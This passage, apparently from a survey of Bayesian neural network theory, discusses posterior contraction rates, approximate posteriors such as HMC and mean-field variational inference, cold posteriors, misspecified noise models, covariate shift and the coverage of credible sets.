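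Regime changes cause a different difficulty. In an example by Alquier and Kengne, the inputs come from one half of the unit cube until a random switch moves the source to the other half. If the source switches with probability q at each step, then γ = 4q(1 − q). For q = 0.01 and 10,000 data points, the effective sample size is 396, which is pessimistic because each half typically receives thousands of inputs. For q = 0.0001, the effective sample size is 4, and there is a 37% chance that the source never switches, in which case the data contain no information about f0 on the other half.

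The true function stays the same in this example. If it also changes, there is no single true function for the posterior to concentrate around. Suppose the responses are 0 plus noise in the first half of the series and 1 plus noise in the second half, at the same inputs. A posterior over fixed functions then concentrates near ½, which is wrong in both halves.

Data that depend on a learner's own actions are not stationary, because the learner changes its behaviour as the posterior changes. Karagulyan and Alquier cite PAC-Bayes bounds for Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions affect the next state, but note that these bounds depend on coefficients that are unknown in practice.

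The identity for fractional posteriors still holds in this setting, provided that each input depends only on the past and the new noise is independent of the past. However, it guarantees accuracy only where the learner has collected data. If a learner tries one action 9,995 times and another 5 times, an error of 1 in the predicted payoff of the second action adds only 0.0005 to the mean squared error over the data. The posterior can therefore contract on average over the visited inputs and still badly underestimate the second action's payoff, and the learner may never try that action often enough to correct the estimate.

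## Posteriors as they are computed in practice

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large neural network exactly, because its normalising constant is an integral over every weight, so practitioners draw approximate samples from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it. The contraction theorems concern the exact posterior or, in a few cases, the best possible fit from a family of simpler distributions. Whether the theorems describe the posteriors people use depends on how good the approximation is and on whether the data follow the assumed model.

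### Sampling and fitting

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior density. In each iteration, the algorithm gives the particle a random push and follows its motion for a fixed time in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient of the log posterior over the whole data set. The steps introduce numerical error, so the algorithm accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that exactly corrects for it. In the long run the accepted positions follow the posterior, although a finite run may miss important regions.

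Mean-field variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. It considers distributions Q under which all weights are independent, usually normal distributions with a separate mean and variance for each weight. It then looks for the Q that maximises the evidence lower bound,

E_Q log L − KL(Q‖Π),

where L is the likelihood and Π the prior. This Q is also the closest one to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The method needs only two numbers per weight, so it scales to large networks, but it cannot represent any correlation between weights.

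### Sixty million passes through the data

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at a scale that would be impractical in applications, to study the posterior itself. Their image network was a 20-layer residual network with about 270,000 weights, trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. Their text network classified film reviews as positive or negative and had far more weights than training reviews. Both networks had independent Gaussian priors on the weights.

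They also removed two common techniques that do not fit a Bayesian model. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so they replaced it. Data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, has no clean interpretation as a likelihood, so they left it out.

On CIFAR-10, each iteration took 70,248 steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The experiment used three chains of 290 iterations and discarded the first 50 of each. In total, the chains made about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training.

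Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence by comparing the variance of the pooled chains with the variance within each chain. The statistic, R̂, is close to 1 if the chains cover the same range and larger if each is stuck in its own region. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For some individual weights it was very large, so the chains had not explored the whole space of weights. This matters less for the contraction theorems, which concern only functions. Izmailov and colleagues point out that no diagnostic can rule out that every chain missed an important region.

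The table compares the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results on CIFAR-10 with those of methods that need less computation. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, here 50 of them. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is the noisy gradient method that researchers also use to estimate learning coefficients. The last column gives the share of clean test images on which a method predicts the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Its first entry compares one Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain with the other two.

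| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

A posterior over a network with more than six weights per image generalised better than a single trained network of the same design. The experiment used a fixed number of images, so it does not measure a contraction rate.

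Izmailov and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is closer to the setting of the theorems. They drew a random network with three hidden layers of 100 units, generated 120 noisy data points from it, and sampled from the posterior of a network with the same architecture. The network has about 20,600 weights, or 170 per data point. Two independent chains gave almost identical predictions, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the posterior mean. This case is favourable because the true weights came from the prior.

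### Worse results on corrupted images

The corrupted images are the CIFAR-10 test images after 16 kinds of damage, each at five intensities. On these images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did no better than a single trained network and was eight percentage points behind Langevin dynamics. Among the samplers that need less computation, those that matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's predictions most closely on these images were also less robust than plain Langevin dynamics. Good results on corrupted images may thus indicate a poor approximation to the posterior.

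Izmailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the individual samples, each of which fits the training data less well than a trained network does. Averaging hundreds of samples more than makes up for this on clean images but not on damaged ones. In a test on handwritten digits with strong added noise, a trained network classified nearly 60% correctly and a single posterior sample only about 20%.

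These results are consistent with the contraction theorems, which bound the error on new inputs from the same source as the training data. They show that a posterior can predict well on such inputs but poorly on inputs from other sources.

### How extra weights change the posterior

According to Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, recent samplers handle larger data sets and networks than earlier ones, often with each chain starting from the weights of a trained network (a warm start). They study how the posterior changes as a network grows. They call a network over-parameterised if it has more hidden units than it needs to represent the process that generated the data, which is a weaker condition than having more weights than data points.

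Their simplest example is the linear network

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M) x,

which uses 2M weights to describe a single slope. Suppose that the prior is standard normal and the data determine the slope to be 1. By symmetry, each product aₘbₘ then has posterior mean 1/M. Each weight on its own has mean zero, and its variance approaches the prior variance as M grows. With M = 100, the covariance between the two weights of a unit is only 0.01, so a plot of any two weights looks almost the same as under the prior. The slope is nevertheless 1, because a hundred small covariances add up.

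Kobialka and colleagues call this resemblance prior conformity. For deep ReLU networks without constants, they also prove an identity that shows where to expect it. Let d_l be the number of weights in layer l, S_l the sum of their squares and τ² the prior variance, the same for every layer. Then

E S_l − τ² d_l

has the same value in every layer, where the average is over the posterior. The prior average of S_l is τ² d_l, so the data change the sum of squares by the same amount in each layer. Consider a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, whose layers have 1,000, 10,000 and 100 weights. If τ² = 1 and the data add 50 to each sum, the changes are 5%, 0.5% and 50%. The largest layer therefore stays closest to its prior.

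The redundancy also has a simple structure in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where several copies can replace a single unit without changing the function, each taking a share of the unit's squared weights. Kobialka and colleagues show that near the smallest weights that fit the data, these shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2, where p is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and two copies, each share is ½ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14. A wide network thus has a continuous family of equally probable weight settings for the same function, which the weight budget does not take into account.

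The experiments used up to 10 million samples from 10,000 chains, mostly on small tabular data sets. In small networks, different chains stayed in separate regions of the weight space. In large ones, the pooled samples formed a single smooth distribution. The posteriors of the middle layers resembled their priors, while those of the first and last layers did not. The weights remained correlated in complicated ways, and there was no sign that large networks ignored the data. A measure of predictive quality levelled off after 10 to 20 chains.

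Greater width can also make a sampler less likely to get stuck. In the linear-slope setting with a positive input, a ReLU network has zero gradient when all its hidden units are inactive, and a chain that reaches such a point can stop moving. If the hidden weights are symmetric around zero, all M hidden units are inactive with probability 2^(−M), which is 25% for two units and about one in a million for twenty.

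The analysis of copies is local and assumes that the posterior places much of its probability near the smallest weights that fit the data. The study shows that weights can look almost exactly like the prior while the function depends strongly on the data. Because it keeps each data set fixed, it does not show that wide networks contract around the true function.

### Cold posteriors

A tempered posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior density π(w) to the power 1/T:

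p_T(w | data) ∝ (L(w) π(w))^(1/T).

The ordinary posterior has temperature T = 1, and a cold posterior has T below 1. At T = 0.1 each data point counts ten times, and as T tends to zero the distribution shrinks to the most probable weights.

Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that the ordinary posterior predicted systematically worse than a single network trained by gradient descent. Cooling the posterior, which in effect counts the data more than once, improved the predictions significantly, for example for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Cooling should not help if the prior and the likelihood are right.

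Data augmentation accounts for much of the cold posterior effect on images. Izmailov and colleagues reran the sampling code of Wenzel and colleagues with and without augmentation. Cooling to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without it. One interpretation is that the augmented copies are extra data that are not counted in the likelihood, and cooling partly makes up for this. The highest accuracy in the comparison, 91.1%, still came from a cold posterior with augmentation and batch normalisation.

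Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified film reviews most accurately at T = 1, out of six temperatures tested between 0.03 and 10. Wenzel and colleagues had found that cooling helped on film reviews too, but their sampler uses small batches of data and omits the accept-or-reject step. Both shortcuts tend to spread the samples too widely, and cooling can compensate for that.

Laurence Aitchison offers another explanation in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020). He argues that the usual likelihood is wrong for curated data sets, which keep an image only if its labellers agree. If three labellers choose independently and each picks "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2, all three pick "cat" with probability 0.512 and "dog" with probability 0.008. Requiring agreement therefore raises the odds of "cat" over "dog" from 4:1 to 64:1. The correct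 likelihood for an image that passes the filter is the usual one raised to the third power, which has an effect similar to that of a cold posterior.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion without modelling the labellers. They argue that common priors greatly overestimate the label noise in data sets such as CIFAR, where relabelling an image would give little new information. They also show that in Gaussian process regression a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior under a different prior. Tempering with T < 1 multiplies the kernel and the noise variance by T, which reduces the posterior's spread and leaves its mean unchanged. There is no such exact equivalence in classification.

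Wenzel and colleagues also suspected the Gaussian prior on the weights. Evidence from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo counts against this as a general explanation. On the film reviews, a Gaussian prior, a mixture of two Gaussians and the heavier-tailed logistic prior gave accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%. Every prior variance that Izmailov and colleagues tried outperformed ordinary training. The prior could still be at fault by making confident predictions too unlikely. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) examines this possibility.

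Cooling can also help when the inputs change. In the experiment with noisy digits, cooling to T = 0.001 brought Hamiltonian Monte Carlo up to the level of a trained network.

### Cooling and the fractional posteriors of the theorems

The fractional posteriors of the contraction theorems go the other way, since they raise the likelihood to a power η below one. For the likelihood, a temperature of 0.1 corresponds to η = 10. The proofs do not extend to such powers. For regression with unit noise and fixed inputs, the average of the powered likelihood ratio is

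E R(f)^η = exp(η(η − 1) Σᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − f0(Xᵢ))²/2).

Consider the likelihood ratio of f to f0, raised to the power η and averaged over data generated by f0 with Gaussian noise of variance 1. If f misses f0 by 0.1 at each of 100 training inputs, this average is 0.88 for η = ½ and about 3 × 10^19 for η = 10. The simple argument for fractional posteriors (η < 1) integrates the average over all wrong functions, so it fails for cold posteriors (η > 1). Cold posteriors may still be consistent, but a proof would need some other control on overfitting.

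Whether the power η should be above or below 1 depends on how the likelihood is wrong. In regression with an assumed noise variance of 1, raising the likelihood to the power η is like assuming a variance of 1/η. The data therefore get their correct weight at η = 10 if the true variance is 0.1, and at η = 0.1 if it is 10. The image benchmarks seem to resemble the first case, because their labels contain less noise than the models assume.

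### A wrong noise model

Even a model with the right average noise can fail. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrate this with linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Each data point has 50 independent standard normal inputs, and the response is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise of variance 1/40. The candidate models use the first p inputs, for p from 0 to 50, and assume a constant but unknown noise variance. On these data the posterior soon predicts well and concentrates on the correct value, p = 4.

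They then change the data. Each point independently has probability 1/2 of having all its inputs and its response exactly zero. Otherwise it follows the old formula, but with noise of variance 1/20. The average noise variance is still 1/40, and the true regression function is still the one with four inputs. The points at zero lie exactly on that function.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the posterior moves to models with many more inputs than the best model. Up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error is around three times that of the best model. It eventually recovers, but needs more data to do so with 100 inputs than with 50. They infer that with an unlimited number of inputs it would never recover. Their evidence is experimental, although Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved inconsistency for a more artificial classification problem.

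Averaging over models causes this. Each candidate model has constant noise, so none can reproduce the true noise, which is zero at the origin and large elsewhere. A mixture of complicated functions can, because the functions have the same value at the origin and different values elsewhere. The mixture therefore assigns a higher probability to the responses than the true regression function with constant noise does, so Bayes' rule gives more posterior weight to the complicated models in it. But the average of these models predicts the response worse than the true regression function does.

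The remedy is to give the data less weight, and SafeBayes uses the data to choose how much less. It tries 25 values of the weight η between 2^(−8) and 1. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the fractional posterior from the points seen so far, and records the expected loss (the negative log of the predicted density) on the next point for a single random draw from that posterior. It selects the η with the smallest total loss. It scores single draws rather than the mixture because a mixture can have a small loss even if every function in it predicts poorly.

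In a related experiment with polynomials and 100 data points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as much data to reach a given error as it did under the correct model, which is as good as one could expect because half the points carry almost no information. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion, the probability of the data under the whole model, did not help.

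SafeBayes takes little computation for linear models, because their posteriors have explicit formulas. With 10,000 data points it would require computing 250,000 posteriors, which is infeasible for neural networks. The supporting theorem also requires the ratio of any two candidate densities to be bounded, which excludes normal noise on an unbounded scale. The theorem applies to an average of the successive posteriors.

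Grünwald and van Ommen chose their data to be difficult, and the effect shrinks if the easy points have a little noise. They leave open how often it arises in real data. But the candidate models include the true function, so the example shows that approximating f0 well is not enough if the noise model is wrong. The contraction theorems for regression assume normal noise of constant variance, and most of them would not cover these data.

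### Variational approximations that contract

For a fractional posterior, a general result limits the error of the best variational approximation. Up to constants that depend on η, its expected divergence from the truth is at most the smallest value, over all Q in the family, of

E_Q ‖f − f0‖² + KL(Q‖Π)/n.

A proof therefore needs only one Q in the family that stays close to f0 and has a small enough KL divergence from the prior. If Q could be the prior restricted to functions within εₙ of f0, this divergence would be minus the log of the prior probability of those functions, and the prior mass condition would be enough. A mean-field family usually does not contain that distribution, so the proof must use another one that has independent weights and an equally small divergence.

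*Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning* (Chérief-Abdellatif, 2019) studies deep ReLU networks with a spike-and-slab prior and a variational family that also sets most weights exactly to zero. The best approximation in this family reaches the near-minimax rate for Hölder functions, as the exact posterior does. If an algorithm does not find the best approximation, the error bound includes a term for the shortfall. The paper also shows that the evidence lower bound can select the depth, width and sparsity without knowledge of the function's smoothness. An algorithm still has to search for a good pattern of nonzero weights.

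Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, avoid the search. Their prior draws every weight from a heavy-tailed distribution multiplied by a tiny scale, so nearly all weights are close to zero but large ones remain possible. The ReLU network has about √n units per layer and slightly more than log n layers, regardless of how smooth f0 is. With ten inputs and n = 10,000, this gives at least 100 units in each of ten layers and about 92,000 weights.

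In the variational family, every weight has an independent distribution of the same heavy-tailed shape, with its own location and scale. For a fractional posterior with any power below one, the best approximation contracts at the rate

(log^γ n / n)^(β/(2β+d)),

where γ is slightly above 3 for distributions with polynomial tails. The theorem adapts to the smoothness, and a version for functions built in stages adapts to their structure. It requires a finite variance, which rules out the Cauchy distribution but allows a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom. With one input, β = 1 and n = 10,000, the rate is about 0.43 ignoring constants, compared with 0.046 without the logarithms.

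### Wide Gaussian networks that ignore the data

Mean-field inference can fail to learn from the data in very wide networks with Gaussian weights. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a fixed data set, the best mean-field approximation converges to the prior over functions, apart from a constant shift, as the width tends to infinity. The result holds for networks of any fixed depth with an odd activation (ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), as for tanh) and a prior output variance that stays bounded as the width grows. The exact posterior instead converges to the Gaussian process posterior, which does learn from the data.

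The linear network illustrates the reason. Its slope is divided by √M under this scaling. Suppose the slope that fits the data is β. Under a mean-field Q the weights are independent, so an average slope of β requires means that satisfy Σₘ E[aₘ] E[bₘ] = √M β. With standard normal priors, KL(Q‖Π) is at least half the sum of the squared means, which is at least √M |β|. In the exact posterior, correlations between aₘ and bₘ can produce the same slope. Each pair needs a correlation of only β/√M, and the total divergence is about β²/2.

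For β = 1 and M = 10,000, the KL divergence from the prior is at least 100 for the mean-field approximation and about 0.5 with correlated weights. The gain in expected log-likelihood from fitting the data is at most proportional to n and does not grow with the width. Once the network is wide enough, the best mean-field approximation therefore stays at the prior.

Coker and colleagues show that, for a network with H hidden layers of width M trained on n data points, the mean and variance of the approximation approach those of the prior if n^(H+1)/M tends to zero. With 1,000 data points, this ratio is small only if the width is far above a million for one hidden layer, or far above 10^12 for three. They describe their bounds as too loose for networks of ordinary size, but in experiments the effect appears at much smaller widths. With two data points whose responses were −1 and 1, a tanh network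 of width 1,000 gave predictions within about 0.01 of the prior mean of zero. On two real data sets, the test error of tanh networks grew with the width.

Odd activations matter because they make a hidden unit's average output zero under the prior. A ReLU unit has a positive average output that depends on the input. If every output weight has mean 1/√M, these averages add up to a function that is not constant, and the change adds only ½ to the KL divergence from the prior at any width. Coker and colleagues use this to construct data that a ReLU network of any width learns from. The advantage may be limited to functions of that shape. On the two-point data set, a very wide ReLU network again stayed near the prior, and on the other data sets wider ReLU networks also tended to fit worse.

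The most important difference from the theorem of Castillo and Egels is the prior's effect on unused units. Under the Gaussian prior, unused units that keep their prior distribution add a random function about as large as the network's output under the prior. To suppress it, Q must concentrate their output weights near zero. Reducing a weight's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 adds 1.8 to the divergence, or 18,000 for 10,000 units. Under the prior of Castillo and Egels, unused weights are already so close to zero that Q can keep their prior distribution, which adds nothing to the divergence.

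Their prior also lets the weights that the network uses move away from zero without a prohibitive penalty. For n = 10,000 the scale is below 10^(−36). Moving a weight to 1 would lower the log prior density by more than 10^73 under a Gaussian prior of that scale, but by only a few hundred under a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Castillo and Egels also let the data grow with the network, while Coker and colleagues let the width grow faster than any power of n their condition requires. The fractional posterior does not explain the difference, because it only amounts to a larger noise variance, and Coker and colleagues' result holds for every noise variance.

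## What the results share and what they say about test error

The table compares the main theorems. In it, β is the smoothness of f0 and d is the number of inputs.

| Prior | Weights compared with n | True function | Data | Posterior | Rate | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of growing width (Lee) | Fewer | Any that sigmoid networks can approximate | Independent | Ordinary | None | No rate to adapt |
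| Spike-and-slab (Polson and Ročková) | More if d > 2β, but fewer active | Hölder, β < d | Independent noise | Ordinary | Near-minimax | Yes, with priors on width and sparsity |
| Gaussian (Kong and Kim) | Fewer | Hölder, or built in stages | Independent | Ordinary | Near-minimax | Yes, with a prior on width |
| Random width, one hidden layer (Nguyen and colleagues) | Random | Hölder, β ≤ 1 | Independent | Fractional | Near-minimax | Yes |
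| Heavy tails, tiny scale (Castillo and Egels) | More | Hölder, or built in stages | Independent | Fractional | Near-minimax | Yes |
| Gaussian, infinite width | Infinitely many | Smoothness β on a sphere | Independent | Ordinary | n^(−min(3/2, β)/(3+d)) | No |
| Positive density, fixed size (Nagayasu and Watanabe) | Any number | A smaller ReLU network | Independent | Ordinary | n^(−1/2), if the error has an expansion | Yes, to the size of the true network |
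| Narrow and wide Gaussian (Zhang and colleagues) | More, but fewer active | Close to a sparse network | Stationary, mixing | Ordinary | Depends on the sparse network | No smoothness class |
| Spike-and-slab (Alquier and Kengne) | More if d > 2β, but fewer active | Hölder | Stationary Markov chain | Fractional | Near-minimax in the effective sample size | No |

### How the theorems pay for extra weights

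In the theorems that allow more weights than data points, most of the weights don't count toward the weight budget. Depending on the theorem, this is because most weights are exactly zero, because they have tiny scales, because the proof uses the Gaussian process limit, or because many weight settings compute the same function when the true function is a small ReLU network. Lee's theorem and Kong and Kim's rely on none of these, so they require fewer weights than data points.

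Unused weights add far more to the negative log of the prior probability under a standard normal prior than under a Cauchy prior with a very small scale. For ten inputs and n = 10,000, Castillo and Egels prescribe about 92,000 weights. Suppose each unused weight must stay within 10^(−25) of zero, because later layers can magnify its effect. Under a standard normal prior, each such weight adds about 58, and 92,000 of them add about 5.3 million. The bound is informative only if the total is at most about 10,000. Under a Cauchy prior with a scale of 10^(−36), the probability that any of the 92,000 weights leaves this range is below one in a million. The unused weights then add almost nothing, but each weight that has to be near 1 adds more than 80.

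Consistency requires less than a near-minimax rate, which also depends on how well the prior suits the smoothness of the true function. An infinitely wide Gaussian network has a fixed smoothness and loses speed whenever f0 has a different one. Heavier tails reduce this loss, as Agapiou and colleagues prove for functions of one variable. Their prior multiplies j^(−1/2−α) by a random number with density proportional to exp(−|t|^p/p) to get the jth coefficient of the function. This number is normal for p = 2 and Laplace for p = 1, and smaller values of p give heavier tails. If the prior is smoother than the truth (α > β), the fractional posterior contracts at the rate

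n^(−β/(2β + p(α−β) + 1)).

The table shows this rate for α = 4, β = 1 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

| Tail index p | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | n^(−1/9) | 0.36 |
| 1 (Laplace) | n^(−1/6) | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | n^(−0.22) | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | n^(−0.30) | 0.06 |
| Limit as p → 0 | n^(−1/3), the minimax rate | 0.046 |

For p ≤ 1, Agapiou and colleagues show that some true function attains this rate, including under the ordinary posterior. If the prior is rougher than the truth, heavy tails do not help, and the rate is n^(−α/(2α+1)) for every p. The safe choice is therefore a smooth prior with heavy tails.

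They prove a similar improvement for over-wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If p tends to zero as n grows, the fractional posterior adapts to every smoothness up to 2. Their simulations, with about as many units as data points, closely match the theory. Depth may also help networks with Gaussian weights to adapt, because the output of such a network at a fixed input has tails like those of p = 2/L, where L is the depth, but this remains a conjecture.

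### From contraction to test error

Suppose that g is a prediction function fitted to earlier data and (X, Y) is a new data point from the same source, with noise of variance one. Since the new noise has mean zero and is independent of X and g,

E(Y − g(X))² = 1 + E(g(X) − f0(X))².

No method can remove the first term. The second term, the excess test error, is the squared distance that the contraction theorems bound when they measure error at new inputs. Polson and Ročková measure error only at the training inputs, so applying their theorem to test error requires a further argument.

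Contraction describes random draws from the posterior, whereas in practice one usually predicts with the posterior mean f̄. The average squared distance of a draw from f0 equals the squared distance of f̄ from f0 plus the posterior variance. The mean is therefore at least as accurate as an average draw. If all the networks and f0 stay between −b and b, then

‖f̄ − f0‖² ≤ M²εₙ² + 4b² Π(‖f − f0‖ > Mεₙ | data).

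The bound b matters because a few extreme functions can greatly change an average. Suppose b = 1 and Mεₙ = 0.1, so the first term is 0.01. If 1% of the posterior probability lies farther away, the second term can be as large as 0.04. For the mean to converge at the same rate, this probability must shrink at least as fast as εₙ², which the definition of contraction does not require.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the posterior probability outside the contraction neighbourhood is exponentially small in n εₙ². The mean of their clipped posterior therefore has an expected squared error of order (log n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)), uniformly over functions with the same smoothness and bound. This version requires the input density to stay above a positive constant. With a different clipping rule, the result holds for any input distribution.

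Another estimate, which needs no bound on the functions, is the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the posterior probability (Franssen and Szabó, 2022, *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*). Once more than half of the probability lies within Mεₙ of f0, this ball has a radius of at most Mεₙ. It must also overlap the ball of radius Mεₙ around f0, since the probabilities of the two balls add up to more than one. Its centre is therefore within 2Mεₙ of f0.

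Similar reasoning applies to classification, where Kong and Kim prove contraction for the probability of a class. With two classes, if a rule picks the class it estimates to be more likely, its error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most twice the average error in the estimated probability. An average error of 0.03 therefore adds at most six percentage points to the lowest possible error rate.

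### How much data a smaller error takes

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error falls like n^(−2β/(2β+d)), so reducing it tenfold takes 10^(1 + d/(2β)) times as much data. The table gives this factor for different input dimensions d.

| Inputs d | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 | 100 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 180 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 3,200 | 100 |
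| 100 | 10^51 | 10^26 | 10^11 |

With β = 1 and ten inputs, an analyst with 10,000 data points would need ten billion to cut the squared error by a factor of ten. If the function depends on only two effective inputs, a million would be enough. These figures apply to the hardest functions in the class, and the error for a particular function may fall faster.

The effective number of inputs can be small when the true function combines pieces that each take few inputs. The piece that is slowest to estimate then sets the contraction rate, and its effective smoothness depends on the pieces that follow it. For example, a piece with smoothness 2 that feeds into a piece with smoothness ½ has an effective smoothness of 1.

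Alternatively, the inputs can lie on a low-dimensional set, even if the function has no special structure. Castillo and Egels use the Minkowski dimension, which is t if the number of cubes of side ε needed to cover the set grows roughly like ε^(−t). The fractional posterior's contraction rate then has any number slightly above t in place of d, up to logarithms, although the prior depends on neither t nor β. If images with 100 pixels all lay on a smooth two-dimensional surface, reducing squared error tenfold at β = 1 would take about 100 times as much data, instead of 10^51 times as much.

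The theorem uses networks with about log n layers of n units each, where n is the number of data points. At n = 10,000, such a network has about 900 million weights, or 90,000 per data point, so the result applies to heavily over-parameterised networks.

In the extreme case where every input is the same point, only one value of f0 has to be estimated, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the squared error falls like 1/n.

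### What a rate leaves open

A contraction rate does not determine the error at a particular n, or which of two methods is more accurate there, because the theorems do not specify the constants. If one method has error n^(−1/4) and another has error 10 n^(−1/3), the second has the better rate but is more accurate only when n exceeds a trillion.

The theorems also show no advantage in accuracy over ordinary fitting. Networks fitted by least squares also reach near-minimax rates, as Schmidt-Hieber proved for sparse networks and Kohler and Langer for fully connected ones. The minimax lower bound applies to every method, so neither approach can beat the other by more than logarithmic factors over the whole class. The Bayesian results differ mainly in adapting to unknown smoothness. The least-squares theorems require a width that depends on this smoothness, and Kong and Kim note that people usually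 choose the width with validation data. A suitable prior makes this step unnecessary, but sampling from the posterior usually takes more computation than fitting a few networks.

The results also do not explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalise. Training produces one setting of the weights, which depends on the starting point and the algorithm, whereas contraction concerns the bulk of the posterior, which can be far from that setting. For example, a draw of 92,000 independent standard normal weights has length about 303, while the most probable setting has length zero. Gradient descent with a penalty on squared weights searches for the most probable setting under the posterior, given a Gaussian prior, and a theorem about typical draws does not apply to it. Theorems about fitted networks usually assume that training succeeds. Franssen and Szabó, for instance, assume that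 the trained network comes close to the smallest possible training error within its class.

None of the theorems gives a contraction rate for smooth functions in the case closest to common practice, which is a dense network of fixed finite width with independent standard Gaussian weights and more weights than data points.

### Inputs from another source

The guarantee on test error assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes while f0 stays the same. If no input is more than R times as likely under the new distribution as under the training distribution, the squared error is at most R times as large. If the new distribution includes inputs that could not have occurred in training, R is infinite and the theorems give no bound on the error under the new distribution.

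*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports how severe the problem can be. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest level of pixelation, a 20-layer network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the same network trained in the ordinary way, although the sampled network was more accurate on normal images.

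Their explanation starts with the corner pixels in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which are zero in every image. The first-layer weights on these pixels multiply zero, so they do not affect the likelihood and keep their prior distribution. When noise makes the corners grey at test time, the network multiplies the noise by random weights. Suppose that 100 such pixels receive noise with standard deviation 0.5 and that the weights are standard normal. The input to each hidden unit then changes by a random amount with standard deviation 5. Ordinary training with a penalty on the weights pushes the same weights to zero, so the trained network ignores these pixels.

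The same happens in any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. If two input features are always equal, for example, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior distribution however much data of the same kind is added. The posterior over functions can therefore contract on the training distribution while part of the posterior over weights does not.

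On MNIST with brightness or fog added, a Bayesian convolutional network with Laplace priors did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, but not significantly on average. Izmailov and colleagues got better results with a new prior that gives first-layer weights a small variance in directions the training data do not occupy. They also found that many approximate methods do not have this problem, so a less faithful approximation to the posterior can be more robust.

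### Credible sets that miss the truth

A 95% credible set holds 95% of the posterior probability. Its coverage is the share of data sets for which it contains f0, ideally also 95%. Contraction does not guarantee this coverage, because the theorems give only upper limits on the size of the set and on the distance from its centre to f0. The set can therefore be much smaller than that distance.

The series prior with normal coefficients gives an example. Let α = 2 and n = 10,000, with noise of variance 1/n on each observed coefficient. The true function is a single wave, with eighth coefficient 0.125 and all others zero, so it has smoothness 1. That coefficient is 12.5 standard errors from zero, but the posterior mean keeps only 23% of it because the prior favours smoother functions. The error is about 0.096, while the 95% credible ball around the posterior mean has a radius of only about 0.035,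 so the ball almost never contains the true function. The posterior is nevertheless consistent, with a contraction rate of n^(−1/5).

*Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2013) describes earlier findings that credible sets usually have good coverage if the prior is rougher than the truth, but can have coverage zero if the prior is smoother. Deliberately choosing a rough prior to avoid this is unattractive because it slows contraction. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) notes that coverage can tend to zero even with Gaussian priors in the standard white noise model.

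Learning the smoothness from the data does not fully solve the problem. A rough function can look smooth if its rough part is too small to detect. A set narrow enough for truly smooth functions will then miss the rough one, while a set wide enough to include it is wider than the smooth ones need. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2014) points out that this affects non-Bayesian methods too, and that adaptive confidence statements generally require conditions on the strength of the signal. Szabó and colleagues prove good coverage for "polished tail" functions, whose fine detail is not much larger than their coarser detail would suggest.

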